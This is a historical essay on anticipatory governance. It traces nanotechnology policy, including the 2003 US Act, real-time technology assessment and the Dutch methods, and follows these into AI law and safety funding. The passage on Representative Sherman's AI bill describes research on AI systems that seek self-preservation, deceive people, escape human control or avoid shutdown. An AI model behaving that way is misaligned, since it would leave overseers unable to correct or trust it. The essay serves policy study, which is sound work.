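# Anticipatory governance from nanotechnology to artificial intelligence

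## Why nanotechnology was studied before its effects were known

Anticipatory governance is an approach to managing new technologies. It developed in the 2000s around nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), by David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University who did much to develop the approach, gives the standard definition. It defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread through society, to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". The capacity has three main parts. Foresight means thinking through several plausible futures. Engagement means discussion between the public and researchers, ideally with each side learning from the other. Integration means that social scientists work alongside scientists and engineers, often in the laboratory.

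Governments had usually been late to investigate a technology's harms. Bosso (2016) contrasts synthetic pesticides with nanotechnology, where publicly funded research on the risks accompanied the technology as it developed. Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues (2010) described an unprecedented "assessment hype" in *Governing Future Technologies*. Within about four years of the launch of the main US programme, Switzerland, Germany and Britain had commissioned reports on nanotechnology's hazards, and two reinsurance companies had published their own. Similar methods have since appeared in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of how many came from nanotechnology.

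### What the word meant around 2000

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, describe nanotechnology as the study, manipulation and design of materials and technologies at the atomic scale. This definition is loose, and Sarewitz and Woodhouse concede in *Small is Powerful* that the work it covers has only smallness in common. Accounts of the field's origin usually start with a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined arranging atoms one by one. Instruments for doing this came in the 1980s, and in 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

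Funding then did much to spread the label. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted 378 scientific papers with "nano" in the title in 1990 and 1,677 in 1991. They attributed the increase mostly to federal funders' growing interest, and were fairly sure that some scientists had renamed their existing work. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated research across US government agencies. By fiscal year 2001 the government was spending more than $400 million a year on the field.

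Most of the work that governments and companies funded was on new materials and devices, such as carbon nanotubes, chemical sensors, denser computer memory and better ways to store hydrogen. Some were already on sale. Sarewitz and Woodhouse mention a firm that sold treated carbon nanotubes, which are very strong fibres, for more than fifty times the price of gold. These products raised familiar worries, such as harm to health or the environment.

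Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, had used the word "nanotechnology" for something much more ambitious. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by fitting molecules together. This proposal is known as molecular manufacturing. Drexler was mostly enthusiastic, but he gave a chapter to the dangers and warned that self-copying machines might outcompete living plants and bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nobody had built an assembler. Sarewitz and Woodhouse called the idea science fiction for the time being, though they knew that one company, Zyvex, was trying to build an assembler.

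The word "nanotechnology" covered both a coating and an imagined machine that could consume the world. Officials did not always distinguish between the two. The brochure that launched the US initiative gave the initiative's ultimate goal as "unprecedented control over the material world", which is much closer to Drexler's vision than to the work on nanotubes.

### The Collingridge dilemma

To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that both are seldom true at the same time. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his statement of the problem. Early on, when control would be easy, people know too little about the consequences to justify it. By the time they can see the consequences, "control has become costly and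 slow".

Early knowledge is scarce because many of a technology's effects do not exist yet. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that they appear only once people build the technology into products, sell it widely and arrange their lives and businesses around it. The same process makes the technology harder to change later. Sarewitz (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, points to lock-in, where earlier choices shut out the alternatives, and to the growing power of those who profit from the technology as it is. The standard keyboard layout is the textbook example of lock-in, because everyone who already types would have to be persuaded to switch to a better one.

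In 2000 nanotechnology was near the start of this process, with large promises and few products. By June 2009 an inventory at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, listed more than 800 consumer products or product lines.

Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was that societies should choose technologies they could correct after a mistake, which had little to do with predicting further ahead. That meant keeping several options available, making systems tolerant of error, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones, since a country can close a small plant more easily than a huge one. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but make much less of these remedies. They find that the literature draws on him most when discussing the shortage of early information. Anticipatory governance has the same emphasis. Its three capacities are mainly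 ways of thinking about a technology earlier and involving more people, and they do less to make it easy to undo once it is in use.

### Four circumstances behind the early start

The dilemma applies to any technology, so it cannot explain why governments acted on nanotechnology, or why they did so around 2000. Four recent events help explain both, though they did not all influence governments in the same way.

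Genetically modified food was the most recent cautionary example. Companies had brought the crops to market before many European consumers had heard of them, and a fierce backlash followed in the late 1990s. Social scientists had begun studying the subject too late for their findings to change much. In 2000, a British House of Lords committee acknowledged that a series of such controversies had damaged public trust in science. Maynard (2008), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that because earlier technologies had been thrust on people with little or no consultation, nanotechnology developers should involve interested parties as early as possible.

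Maynard was writing eight years after the US initiative began, so this is weak evidence of what moved governments in 2000. The campaigners' activities are stronger evidence. Bennett and Sarewitz note that the ETC Group, an activist organisation that had been central to the opposition to genetically modified crops, was already examining nanotechnology in 1999. Its director, Pat Mooney, asked who would profit from it and how it might affect health and the environment. Anyone planning a nanotechnology programme could see that opponents of modified crops had turned their attention to nanotechnology.

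In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a much more frightening argument in *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about intelligent robots. It treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as a single kind of danger because their products might copy themselves and spread. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought a small group might need only knowledge to cause mass destruction with the new technologies. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and proposed "relinquishment", meaning that societies should give up certain lines of research altogether.

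Joy had helped to build the software behind the internet, so nobody could dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Bennett and Sarewitz found 183 mentions of nanotechnology in a database of the popular press for 1999 and 423 for 2000, and they suspect that his essay contributed about as much to the rise as the launch of the US initiative did. Leading scientists reacted with scorn. The chemist Richard Smalley said that self-replicating nanobots were not real and never would be, and a retired IBM research executive recommended a Woody Allen comedy to anyone who was worried. Bennett and Sarewitz suggest, in what they admit is speculation, that scientists insisted runaway replication was impossible because, if it were possible, Joy would have a strong case for stopping some research, which they could not accept. The technical objections might be right whatever the motives were. Joy's scenario soon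 dropped out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's social implications, and government-funded research developed largely without reference to it.

Clinton had announced the US initiative some months before Joy's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have started it. Nor did the essay give officials the idea of funding social research, because they already had a model. The agencies that ran the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, had set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their annual genome budgets for work on its ethical, legal and social implications. Bennett and Sarewitz trace the nanotechnology commitment to that programme and to similar arrangements in climate research and information technology. (Joy co-chaired the committee that recommended the one for information technology.) Bennett and Sarewitz call the commitment top-down. Scholars of science and society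 had not lobbied for it. They had published almost nothing on nanotechnology before the initiative began, and turned to it in about 2001, when federal money appeared.

Those scholars then objected to the model itself. The genome project had paid for good studies of topics such as genetic privacy, but in Sarewitz's account it had "grafted" them onto the science, with no mechanism for using them in decisions about what the science should do. At a government workshop on nanotechnology's social implications in September 2000, Crow and Sarewitz argued more generally that society works hard at advancing technology and also works at responding to its impacts, but makes little effort to connect the two. The purpose of social research was still unsettled, and the workshop's published volume described it in different ways. The introduction presented it as a way to help the country benefit from nanotechnology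 "sooner, better, and with greater confidence", and a later chapter as a way to help policymakers correct the course. Congress took up the idea of a closer connection in a 2003 law on nanotechnology research, which Fisher and Mahajan thought could mark a radical shift in science policy.

The United States also no longer had an office that might have done such work. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 until Congressional Republicans closed it in 1995. Under its charter, the office was to provide early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. In practice it waited for a request from Congress, convened experts and wrote a report. Guston and Sarewitz argue that this routine isolated the office from the research it was assessing, leaving society to cope with whatever scientists proposed. European parliaments kept their technology assessment offices,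 and researchers in the Netherlands had gone further with "constructive technology assessment", which tried to bring social concerns into a technology's design while engineers were still working on it.

The closure probably did little to make officials fund social research on nanotechnology, but it had more effect on where that research was done. Because there was no central office to take on assessment, Guston and Sarewitz saw a "great creative opportunity" to spread it through society. They proposed real-time technology assessment, which would take place inside research programmes as they ran.

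### How the term changed its meaning

The idea of social and natural scientists working together is older than the phrase "anticipatory governance". In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) goes back to 1945, when the physiologist Detlev Bronk told Congress that many problems might never arise if the two worked "hand-in-hand". Guston also cites the futurist Alvin Toffler, who called for an "anticipatory democracy" in *Future Shock*.

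Guston and Risto Karinen looked into the origins of the term "anticipatory governance" in a chapter for Kaiser and colleagues. Their Google Scholar search found sixteen uses, all but one from 2001 or later. The first in connection with nanotechnology was in a 2002 paper by Guston and Sarewitz, who used the phrase for something impossible. They explained that earlier technology assessment had settled for reacting to events because technological development is largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance".

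Within a few years both men had adopted the term for their own programme. Their view of prediction had not changed, but they now distinguished anticipation from it. The 2002 paper already contained the reasoning: nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. Guston later supported the distinction with etymology. "Anticipate" comes from Latin words for taking something in beforehand, which he connects with capacity rather than foretelling. On this view a society can be ready for a technology without knowing what it will do. Guston also places a wide range of measures between simply going ahead with a technology and banning it, including licences, liability rules, technical standards and codes of conduct. In 2008 he and three colleagues proposed pursuing foresight, engagement and integration together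 as a single programme.

Karinen and Guston traced one of the earliest uses of "anticipatory governance" to Gupta's 2001 doctoral thesis on biotechnology. Gupta, Guston and Sarewitz had all been at the same research centre, then at Columbia University, in its founding years, and Gupta later cited the 2002 paper, so a connection is plausible. Writers on public administration had no such link and evidently arrived at the phrase independently in the same years. Some of them did use it to mean predicting the future. Fuerth (2009) used it for a reform of government, which he thought failed to see the longer-term implications of its own decisions.

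The same caution applies to AI. A method counts as a documented transfer only if a citation, a person or an institution links its use in AI to nanotechnology. Without such a link, even very similar methods count as parallel practice. This test will miss some real influence, because people pick up ideas from colleagues and forget where they heard them. Karinen and Guston suspect that this is how the phrase "anticipatory governance" got into the 2002 paper, which Guston co-wrote.

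## Research on social effects, written into law and budgets

The officials who launched the US nanotechnology initiative wanted research on its social effects from the start, but their first attempt to fund it failed. In fiscal year 2001, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder of basic research, invited proposals on nanotechnology's societal implications. It received few and funded none. Congressional staff described the episode in a briefing paper for a 2003 hearing, printed at the start of the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). They drew on a review by a National Academy of Sciences panel, which had identified the reasons for the failure.

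The Academy's panel thought the NSF's directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences was the obvious body to lead such work, but the agency gave it none of that year's nanotechnology research money. Social scientists could therefore apply only by competing directly with physicists and engineers, in a call written mainly for those disciplines, or by joining a team that was applying to open a nanotechnology research centre. The panel thought direct competition had probably been very difficult for social scientists because their goals and methods were so different.

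Social scientists also had difficulty joining research centres. The NSF required every team to offer education, workforce training or public information, and nearly all offered education. Studying societal implications was one of six optional activities, alongside familiar ones such as international collaboration and shared laboratory facilities, and very few teams offered social science. No social scientists sat on the committees that reviewed the proposals, so teams had little reason to expect credit for including social research.

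The panel accepted that the NSF had acted in good faith. The problem was ordinary grant-making procedure, which the NSF began to change. For fiscal year 2003, it required applicants for nanofabrication centres to cover societal implications and included the social science directorate in the review.

### What Congress required in 2003

Congress made this kind of requirement law in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which President George W. Bush signed that December. Section 2(b) lists eleven activities for the national programme, most of which concern research, American leadership and faster commercial use. The tenth is to ensure that researchers and officials consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" while nanotechnology is still in development.

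Congress gave two examples of such concerns: the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". AI came into the law as a possible product of nanotechnology. Kurzweil had described a link between the two fields to the House committee, saying that molecular circuits could keep computers improving after flat silicon chips reached their limits.

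Four clauses set out how the programme should meet the duty. Under clause A, a research programme must identify societal concerns and officials must share the results widely, but the clause does not require anyone to act on them.

Clause B requires each interdisciplinary research centre that the programme funds to include activities addressing societal, ethical and environmental concerns. Such work had been optional in 2001, when nearly all applicants declined to include it. But Congress did not specify how much a centre had to do, so a modest series of talks might have been enough.

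Clause C requires the programme to integrate research on societal concerns with nanotechnology research "insofar as possible". This provision is the closest to what Guston and Sarewitz had been asking for, and the one that Fisher and Mahajan thought potentially radical. The qualifying phrase weakens it, because the agencies running the programme would decide what was possible.

Clause D requires the programme's coordination office to convene "regular and ongoing public discussions" through citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events, "as appropriate". In a citizens' panel, of which a consensus conference is one form, a small group of lay people study a question, hear experts and write recommendations. At an educational event, information may flow only from the experts to the audience, yet officials could choose either format. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress told the council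 of officials overseeing the programme to consider suggestions from these discussions, but the council was free to reject them.

Congress also assigned several bodies to check on the work. Each year the council had to tell Congress how much each agency was spending on the activities in these clauses and how much it proposed to spend next. A presidential advisory panel, drawn mainly from academia and industry, had to assess whether the programme was dealing adequately with societal concerns and report at least every two years. The National Research Council was to examine the same question every three years. The Act also provided for an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to study social effects, identify problems in advance and recommend ways to prevent them.

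Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It divided the total by agency and year but set no amount for social research. Members had considered setting a minimum for it and decided against it.

### The hearing and the rejected 5 per cent

The proposal for a minimum came up on 9 April 2003 at a House science committee hearing with four witnesses: Kurzweil; Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University on nanotechnology's biological and environmental effects; Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in 1986 to prepare society for molecular manufacturing.

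Colvin proposed spending 5 per cent of the nanotechnology budget on social, ethical and environmental research, according to a summary of the session, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). She argued partly that such research would protect the field. She cited DDT and asbestos, and feared that public suspicion could create a "public relations nightmare" and devastate research. Kurzweil backed the figure. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, also raised the idea of a reserved share, right after recalling that the NSF had funded nothing in 2001.

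The usefulness of a reserved share depends on how the work that counts towards it is defined, a problem Colvin saw early. An agency might classify a chemist's invention of a better way to desalinate water as environmental research, for example. Colvin would have called it technology development, and she wanted an advisory panel to classify such cases. She also warned that funders took "societal impact" to mean only social science, which left out studies of how nanoparticles behave in the body. She told members of Congress that if they wanted those studies, they would have to ask for them by name.

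Colvin also thought that social and environmental scientists should review the proposals' work on consequences, but that nanotechnology researchers should decide whether the technology under study was plausible. This would have kept the programme from paying for studies of impossible technologies. It would also have given nanotechnology researchers a veto over which future technologies the programme could fund people to study, and Colvin said most of these researchers doubted that self-replicating machines would work.

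Winner distrusted arrangements that relied on experts. He had more than once seen a "cozy relationship" form between scientists and the ethicists who were supposed to evaluate them. The ethicists then raised only trivial issues because they did not want to offend their colleagues. Winner did not oppose the research, but he wanted several approaches at once, including panels of ordinary citizens. Peterson also preferred wide public discussion to putting all the money into academic social science.

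Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, complained that the committee was putting "all of the sociology and literature majors in charge" of engineers' goals. He thought citizens' panels would give a platform to the "nuts" who had stirred up opposition to modified crops in Europe. Kurzweil replied that open debate was better than the breakdown Europe had experienced, and that debate was different from regulation. The Act follows this distinction quite closely. It provides for study, discussion and reports, but gives the people who carry them out no power to stop or redirect research.

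Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was more worried about superhuman intelligence than about toxic particles. He asked each witness how many years any branch of nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence surpassing any known human's. He advised them to choose a comfortably distant date, though he added that "we will forget your answer in less than a decade". Kurzweil answered 26 years, Colvin 45 and Peterson 25 to 30, which put the event between 2028 and 2048. Winner said he hoped it would never happen and asked why the public should pay to create its successors.

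Three weeks later the committee amended the bill. It accepted a proposal from Sherman that, according to SpaceNews, clarified that research on societal concerns covered environmental implications and the possible development of "non-human intelligence". Sherman also proposed requiring the government to spend 5 per cent of its nanotechnology research budget on social and ethical analysis. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reports that members argued over whether Congress should set an amount at all, then voted the amendment down. The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 per cent would have been about $118 million.

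The full House passed the bill on 7 May. By then it included small panels of citizens to look at social and ethical implications, according to Semiconductor Digest's *House hands over $2.36 billion to nanotech; next stop is the Senate* (2003). In November both chambers agreed on a final text, which replaced "non-human intelligence" with AI that "exceeds human capacity". Sherman had widened the list of subjects for study but secured no money to study them.

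### The centres and their share of the money

In 2005 the NSF created two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society instead of a single Preparedness Center. It awarded $6.2 million over five years to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara. Guston directed the Arizona centre, which put real-time technology assessment into practice. The Santa Barbara researchers studied nanotechnology's history, its place in the global economy, and how experts and the public perceived its risks. The NSF renewed both grants in 2010, and each centre lasted about a decade.

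These grants were large for social science but tiny compared with nanotechnology funding. Together the first two awards came to about $2.2 million a year. Congress had authorised an average of $920 million a year for the five agencies, so the centres received the equivalent of about a quarter of 1 per cent. Sherman's 5 per cent would have been about $46 million a year, roughly twenty times as much.

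Besides the centres, the NSF funded smaller projects on social questions and work on them inside its technical centres. The total share of the initiative's budget that went to social research is hard to establish because budget reports combined it with other spending. At first they put it in one category with education and with health and safety research. Later they separated health and safety but left social research with education. That combined category received roughly 2 per cent of the initiative's budget around 2010, so social research alone received less. Congress had asked for annual figures on this spending, but readers could not tell from the published categories how much went to social research, a problem similar to Colvin's worry about definitions.

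Even the $920 million understates the total. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes that the Act did not cover several of the agencies funding nanotechnology, including the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health. Across all agencies, the government spent about $20.9 billion on nanotechnology between fiscal years 2001 and 2015, peaking at $1.9 billion in 2010.

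The Act authorised funding only through fiscal year 2008. Members of Congress introduced bills to renew the Act in three later Congresses, but none became law. Many of its other provisions had no end date, including the duty to consider societal concerns, and agencies continued to fund nanotechnology through the annual budget. The social research was less secure because it depended on two grants. After they ran out, the main institutions that had carried out the legal duty came to an end, though the duty itself remained in force.

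The Dutch government and its partners reserved a fixed share of nanotechnology funding, which the House committee had refused to do. In the 2000s the national nanotechnology consortium, NanoNed, included a programme of constructive technology assessment led by Arie Rip, one of the method's founders. The social researchers belonged to the same consortium as the scientists they studied. Its successor, NanoNextNL, ran from 2010 and reserved 15 per cent of its budget for risk analysis and technology assessment, three times the share that Sherman had wanted. A fixed share was clearly workable, at least in a small country with a single consortium. The 15 per cent covered toxicology as well as social research, however, so not all of it went to social scientists.

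### The same structure in AI law

Congress built much the same structure for AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires a committee of federal agencies to write a strategic plan that supports research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". The list matches the one from 2003 almost word for word, apart from the addition of safety, security and bias. An advisory committee must assess whether the initiative deals adequately with such issues, as the nanotechnology panel had to.

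This transfer is documented, and it ran through the House science committee. Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas introduced the AI bill there in 2020. Both appear in the House Committee on Science's list of members for the 2003 hearing, and SpaceNews names Johnson as a co-sponsor of the nanotechnology bill. The drafters need not have worked directly from the nanotechnology law, because the committee had made a habit of the design and had used a similar one for a 2018 law on quantum computing.

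The AI law repeats some of the 2003 duties in altered form. Under the law, the NSF funds national AI research institutes. An institute that focuses on one economic sector, such as health or farming, must also examine the ethical, social and safety implications of AI in that sector. This duty resembles clause B. Congress also told the NSF to report on options for requiring an ethics or risk statement in grant applications. Kurzweil made a similar suggestion in 2003, when he said that every nanotechnology proposal could address its potential dangers.

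The AI law left out other parts of the nanotechnology law. It provides for public outreach through conferences and educational events but does not mention citizens' panels. It neither orders a national centre for social research nor reserves a share of the budget. It mostly kept the duty to include social questions and report on them, which had been the cheaper part of the 2003 arrangement.

Congress has also shown interest in the narrower question of how AI affects jobs. The 2020 law ordered a National Academies study of it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that a draft bill from June 2026 would go further by having the Labor Department collect data and produce forecasts. A workshop of economists, AI specialists, companies, unions and officials would judge how well the Bureau of Labor Statistics understands AI's effect on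 work. These measures could give policymakers earlier warning of changes in employment. They are closer to economic measurement than to the broad inquiry of 2003, and the proposal does not connect them to nanotechnology.

### Sherman's second attempt

Sherman himself is a more direct link between the two technologies. *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), from his congressional office, contains a speech he gave on 14 June 2026. In it he recalled telling graduates in 2005 that a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people was about three decades away. He then said he had "recently introduced" the most important legislation he would ever introduce.

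The speech clearly echoes the 2003 hearing. Sherman repeated his old comparison with the Neanderthals, who fared badly when a more intelligent species arrived. He also told the graduates that a picture of the future that looks like science fiction might be wrong, but one that does not is certainly wrong. Peterson had told him almost exactly this at the hearing, when he asked about superhuman intelligence.

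The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency for measurement and technical standards. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and to prevent these traits. Congressman Brad Sherman's office says in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that his staff developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

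Four days after the speech, Sherman drafted two amendments to add related ideas to a House bill more than a thousand pages long. One, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would state Congress's opinion that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control such traits, but it would not create a programme or provide money. The other would expand a definition in the bill to include AI that might cause a widespread loss of human control, deceive people in pursuit of its goals, or avoid being shut down.

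Sherman himself carried his concern from nanotechnology to AI, so this counts as a documented transfer, but his method changed. In 2003 he wanted a share of the budget for studying society and ethics in general. His AI bill would mainly fund technical work on one danger, and his office speaks of spending "a few million" without giving a percentage. He also now treats whether machines might become dangerous as largely an engineering question, and wants engineers to build what he calls a small box to watch the big one.

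His case for the bill understates the existing research. His office says virtually nobody is working to stop AI from forming its own ambitions, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ researchers on this problem, and in July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million international fund for it. A better argument for public money is that companies have commercial reasons to underfund the work or keep unwelcome results private. The bill's terms are also a problem, because evaluators can test whether a system tries to avoid shutdown but have no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system could pursue harmful goals without being self-aware.

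### Who pays for research on AI's social effects

In the United States, the nearest successor to the nanotechnology centres is probably the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, led by the University of Maryland. In 2023 the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology awarded it $20 million over five years. Alongside technical research, it studies how to involve the public in designing AI systems and how people come to trust them. Its grant is more than three times Arizona State's first, without adjusting for inflation. It is also one of the NSF's AI research institutes, so its social research is part of the main technical programme, whereas social scientists in 2001 had to compete with that programme from outside.

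British public funders have set up larger programmes. Responsible AI UK began in 2023 with £31 million to connect researchers across disciplines and fund projects on the responsible use of AI. Bridging Responsible AI Divides received £15.9 million to bring the arts and humanities into the field. At least part of Responsible AI UK can be traced to earlier work on nanotechnology through Jack Stilgoe, a member of its leadership team. He organised and wrote about public discussions of nanotechnology in the 2000s and later helped to develop the framework of responsible innovation.

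Besides its alignment fund, the AI Security Institute has paid for projects on what it calls systemic safety, meaning the protection of the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI. This work overlaps with societal-implications research on subjects such as fraud and misinformation. However, it starts from a list of possible harms to prevent, whereas the nanotechnology centres also asked who would benefit from the technology and what kind of future people wanted.

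AI companies have created their own social research teams, which have no close precedent in the nanotechnology programmes. Anthropic's societal impacts team uses software to sort large numbers of conversations with the company's model, Claude, into topics without people reading each one. Since February 2025 the company has used this method to publish an economic index showing which work tasks people bring to Claude. In September 2025 OpenAI's economists and academic colleagues published a similar study of how people use ChatGPT. These teams can observe a technology's effects while its makers are still changing it, which Guston and Sarewitz had hoped to do with much poorer information. Outsiders could hardly do the same studies because the companies hold the data.

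That access comes with a stronger form of the risk that Winner described in 2003. The social scientists in a university laboratory usually had their own department and grant, whereas a company's researchers depend on the company for their salaries, their data and often permission to publish. No law requires these companies to maintain such a team, spend a given amount on it or report what it found. The team's findings can still be valuable, particularly when the company releases enough data for others to check them. The methods come from data science and economics and have no known link to the nanotechnology centres, so this is parallel practice.

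The idea of reserving a share of research funding has also returned, at a much higher percentage. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in the journal *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They thought technical progress was outrunning the ability to control the systems and could end in catastrophe, whereas Colvin wanted her 5 per cent partly to keep the public's confidence in a field she expected to be beneficial. Their proposal is best treated as parallel practice, since they did not derive their figure from the nanotechnology debate.

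A legal minimum for spending on AI safety would raise Colvin's problem of classification on a larger scale. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also more profitable, and a company could count the whole cost as safety spending. To enforce the minimum, a legislature would need auditors with access to the accounts and a definition of safety spending narrow enough to exclude ordinary product development.

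Without such enforcement, a promised share may not be delivered in full. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after making the promise.

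## Real-time technology assessment, step by step

In 2002, Guston and Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, a detailed programme for what researchers should do with money set aside for social research. It has four components: studies of comparable technologies from the past, maps of current research, tracking of public attitudes, and assessments in which scientists and lay people consider possible effects together. Each component relied on established techniques. The new idea was to run all four at once, alongside the laboratory work, so that each supplied material for the others.

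One of their examples is artificial zeolites. Zeolites are crystals, made mostly of aluminium, silicon and oxygen, that are full of pores about the size of a molecule. Chemists were working on artificial ones whose pores would trap particular pollutants. In principle, someone could release the crystals into dirty air to float about and clean it, but people would also breathe them in.

### The four components, applied to zeolites

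Guston and Sarewitz introduced the zeolite example only when they discussed public attitudes, but the earlier steps would also apply to it.

Analogical case studies start from past innovations that changed society. Researchers find out who responded to each one, what those people did, and which routes they used, such as courts or protests. This produces hypotheses and factors to watch in the new case, but not a forecast, because every case has its own circumstances. For zeolites, asbestos would be an obvious comparison, since it is a useful mineral whose dust turned out to cause fatal lung disease. In villages in central Turkey, erionite, a natural zeolite with fibrous crystals, has caused the cancer associated with asbestos. Crop spraying would be another comparison, because it also releases a substance over people who may not have agreed to it. The choice of cases affects which problems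 researchers notice. Someone who looked only at catalytic converters might not think of lung disease or consent.

Research program mapping starts from publications, patents and interviews with scientists. Researchers use software to search the texts and count who publishes on what, and they repeat this over time. They also show the map to the scientists on it, who can correct it. The map shows which laboratories are doing what and where the gaps are. A simple map of nanotechnology from 1995 showed a wide range of researchers with little exchange between them. A zeolite map would identify the chemists designing pores and anyone studying what the crystals do in the body. If those two groups never cited each other, that gap would be a good place for the assessors to start.

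Communication and early warning covers what the public hears and thinks. Researchers analyse media coverage, study people's hopes and concerns, and run repeated surveys to see how attitudes change. They measure emotion as well as opinion, because fear affects how people judge a risk. They aim to find issues that could stop a technology before much of it has been developed, and to learn which groups believe they have something at stake. With zeolites, the likely concerns are inhalation and the crystals' effects on the wider environment. The groups might include people with asthma and companies that sell ordinary air filters.

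Technology assessment and choice draws on all of this. Assessors visit laboratories to learn what the scientists are doing and where they think it will lead, then write initial scenarios of the effects. Scientists and lay people discuss the scenarios, perhaps in a citizens' panel or a focus group, and look for ways to increase the benefits and reduce the harms. Afterwards the assessors track whether the discussions changed anything. For example, a zeolite scenario might begin with a city releasing crystals on smoggy days. A lay participant might ask where the crystals go afterwards, and the chemists might then consider fixing them inside a chimney filter. Guston and Sarewitz wanted people to raise such concerns before companies committed to a product.

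### How the scheme differs from the Dutch one

Constructive technology assessment, the Dutch method, had similar aims. Johan Schot and Arie Rip described it as a way to "broaden the design of new technologies" by feeding assessments back to the people building them. Its practitioners map a technology's development and the parties with an interest in it, and arrange discussions between innovators and the public. They also run early, controlled trials of the technology to find unexpected effects.

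Guston and Sarewitz kept the mapping and the discussions but dropped the trials. Their assessors would join research that was still producing basic knowledge, and they would use opinion polls, focus groups and scenarios to explore what might follow. They also added repeated measurement of what people know and value, and systematic use of history.

Dropping the trials let assessors start earlier but deprived them of physical evidence, such as where zeolite crystals settle when released in a sealed chamber. A focus group can show only what people expect or fear. Real-time technology assessment can therefore produce good evidence about attitudes and research plans but very little about the technology's physical effects, so someone else has to do the toxicology.

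### From S to S′: a test without a control

Guston and Sarewitz also proposed a way to find out whether their scheme made any difference. In its idealised form it has six steps:

1. Assessors work with a laboratory to write an initial scenario of the technology's effects, S.
2. The laboratory's scientists discuss S with lay people, and together they develop two alternatives, S′ and S″.
3. The scientists talk the alternatives over with colleagues. They may then choose different research questions, applications or potential customers.
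4. The lay participants learn about the research and its possible uses.
5. Both groups record what they did and thought, in interviews, online surveys or diaries.
6. The assessors document whether S′ or S″ has emerged instead of S.

For zeolites, S might be releasing the crystals into the open air, S′ fixing them inside a filter, and S″ making crystals that break down harmlessly after use. If the chemists spent the following year attaching crystals to a filter, the assessors would record a move from S to S′. A chemist's diary might show that the idea came from a participant's question about lungs.

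The hypothesis being tested is that such discussions lead scientists to make choices that promote good effects and reduce bad ones. The records can show whether a laboratory's plans changed, when they changed, and why the scientists thought they did. Diaries kept at the time are better evidence than memories collected years later. The hypothesis would look wrong, and the scheme ineffective, if one laboratory after another held the discussions and carried on with S.

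The test cannot show what the scientists would have done without the discussions. Laboratories often change direction because an experiment fails, a grant runs out or a rival publishes first. The chemists might have turned to filters because their crystals would not stay in the air. To separate these explanations, the assessors would need to compare similar laboratories that held no discussions, preferably chosen at random. The 2002 design includes no such comparison. The assessors could add one fairly cheaply by starting the discussions a year later in half the laboratories and comparing the two halves in the meantime, though it would be hard to find enough laboratories doing similar work.

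The assessors also have an interest in finding a change, because they help to write S, organise the discussions and then judge the outcome. If S is crude, almost any later development will count as a departure from it. A departure from S need not be an improvement, either. A filter might spare people's lungs but remove far less pollution than free-floating crystals would, and the assessors would still record a move to S′.

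### What the Arizona State centre built

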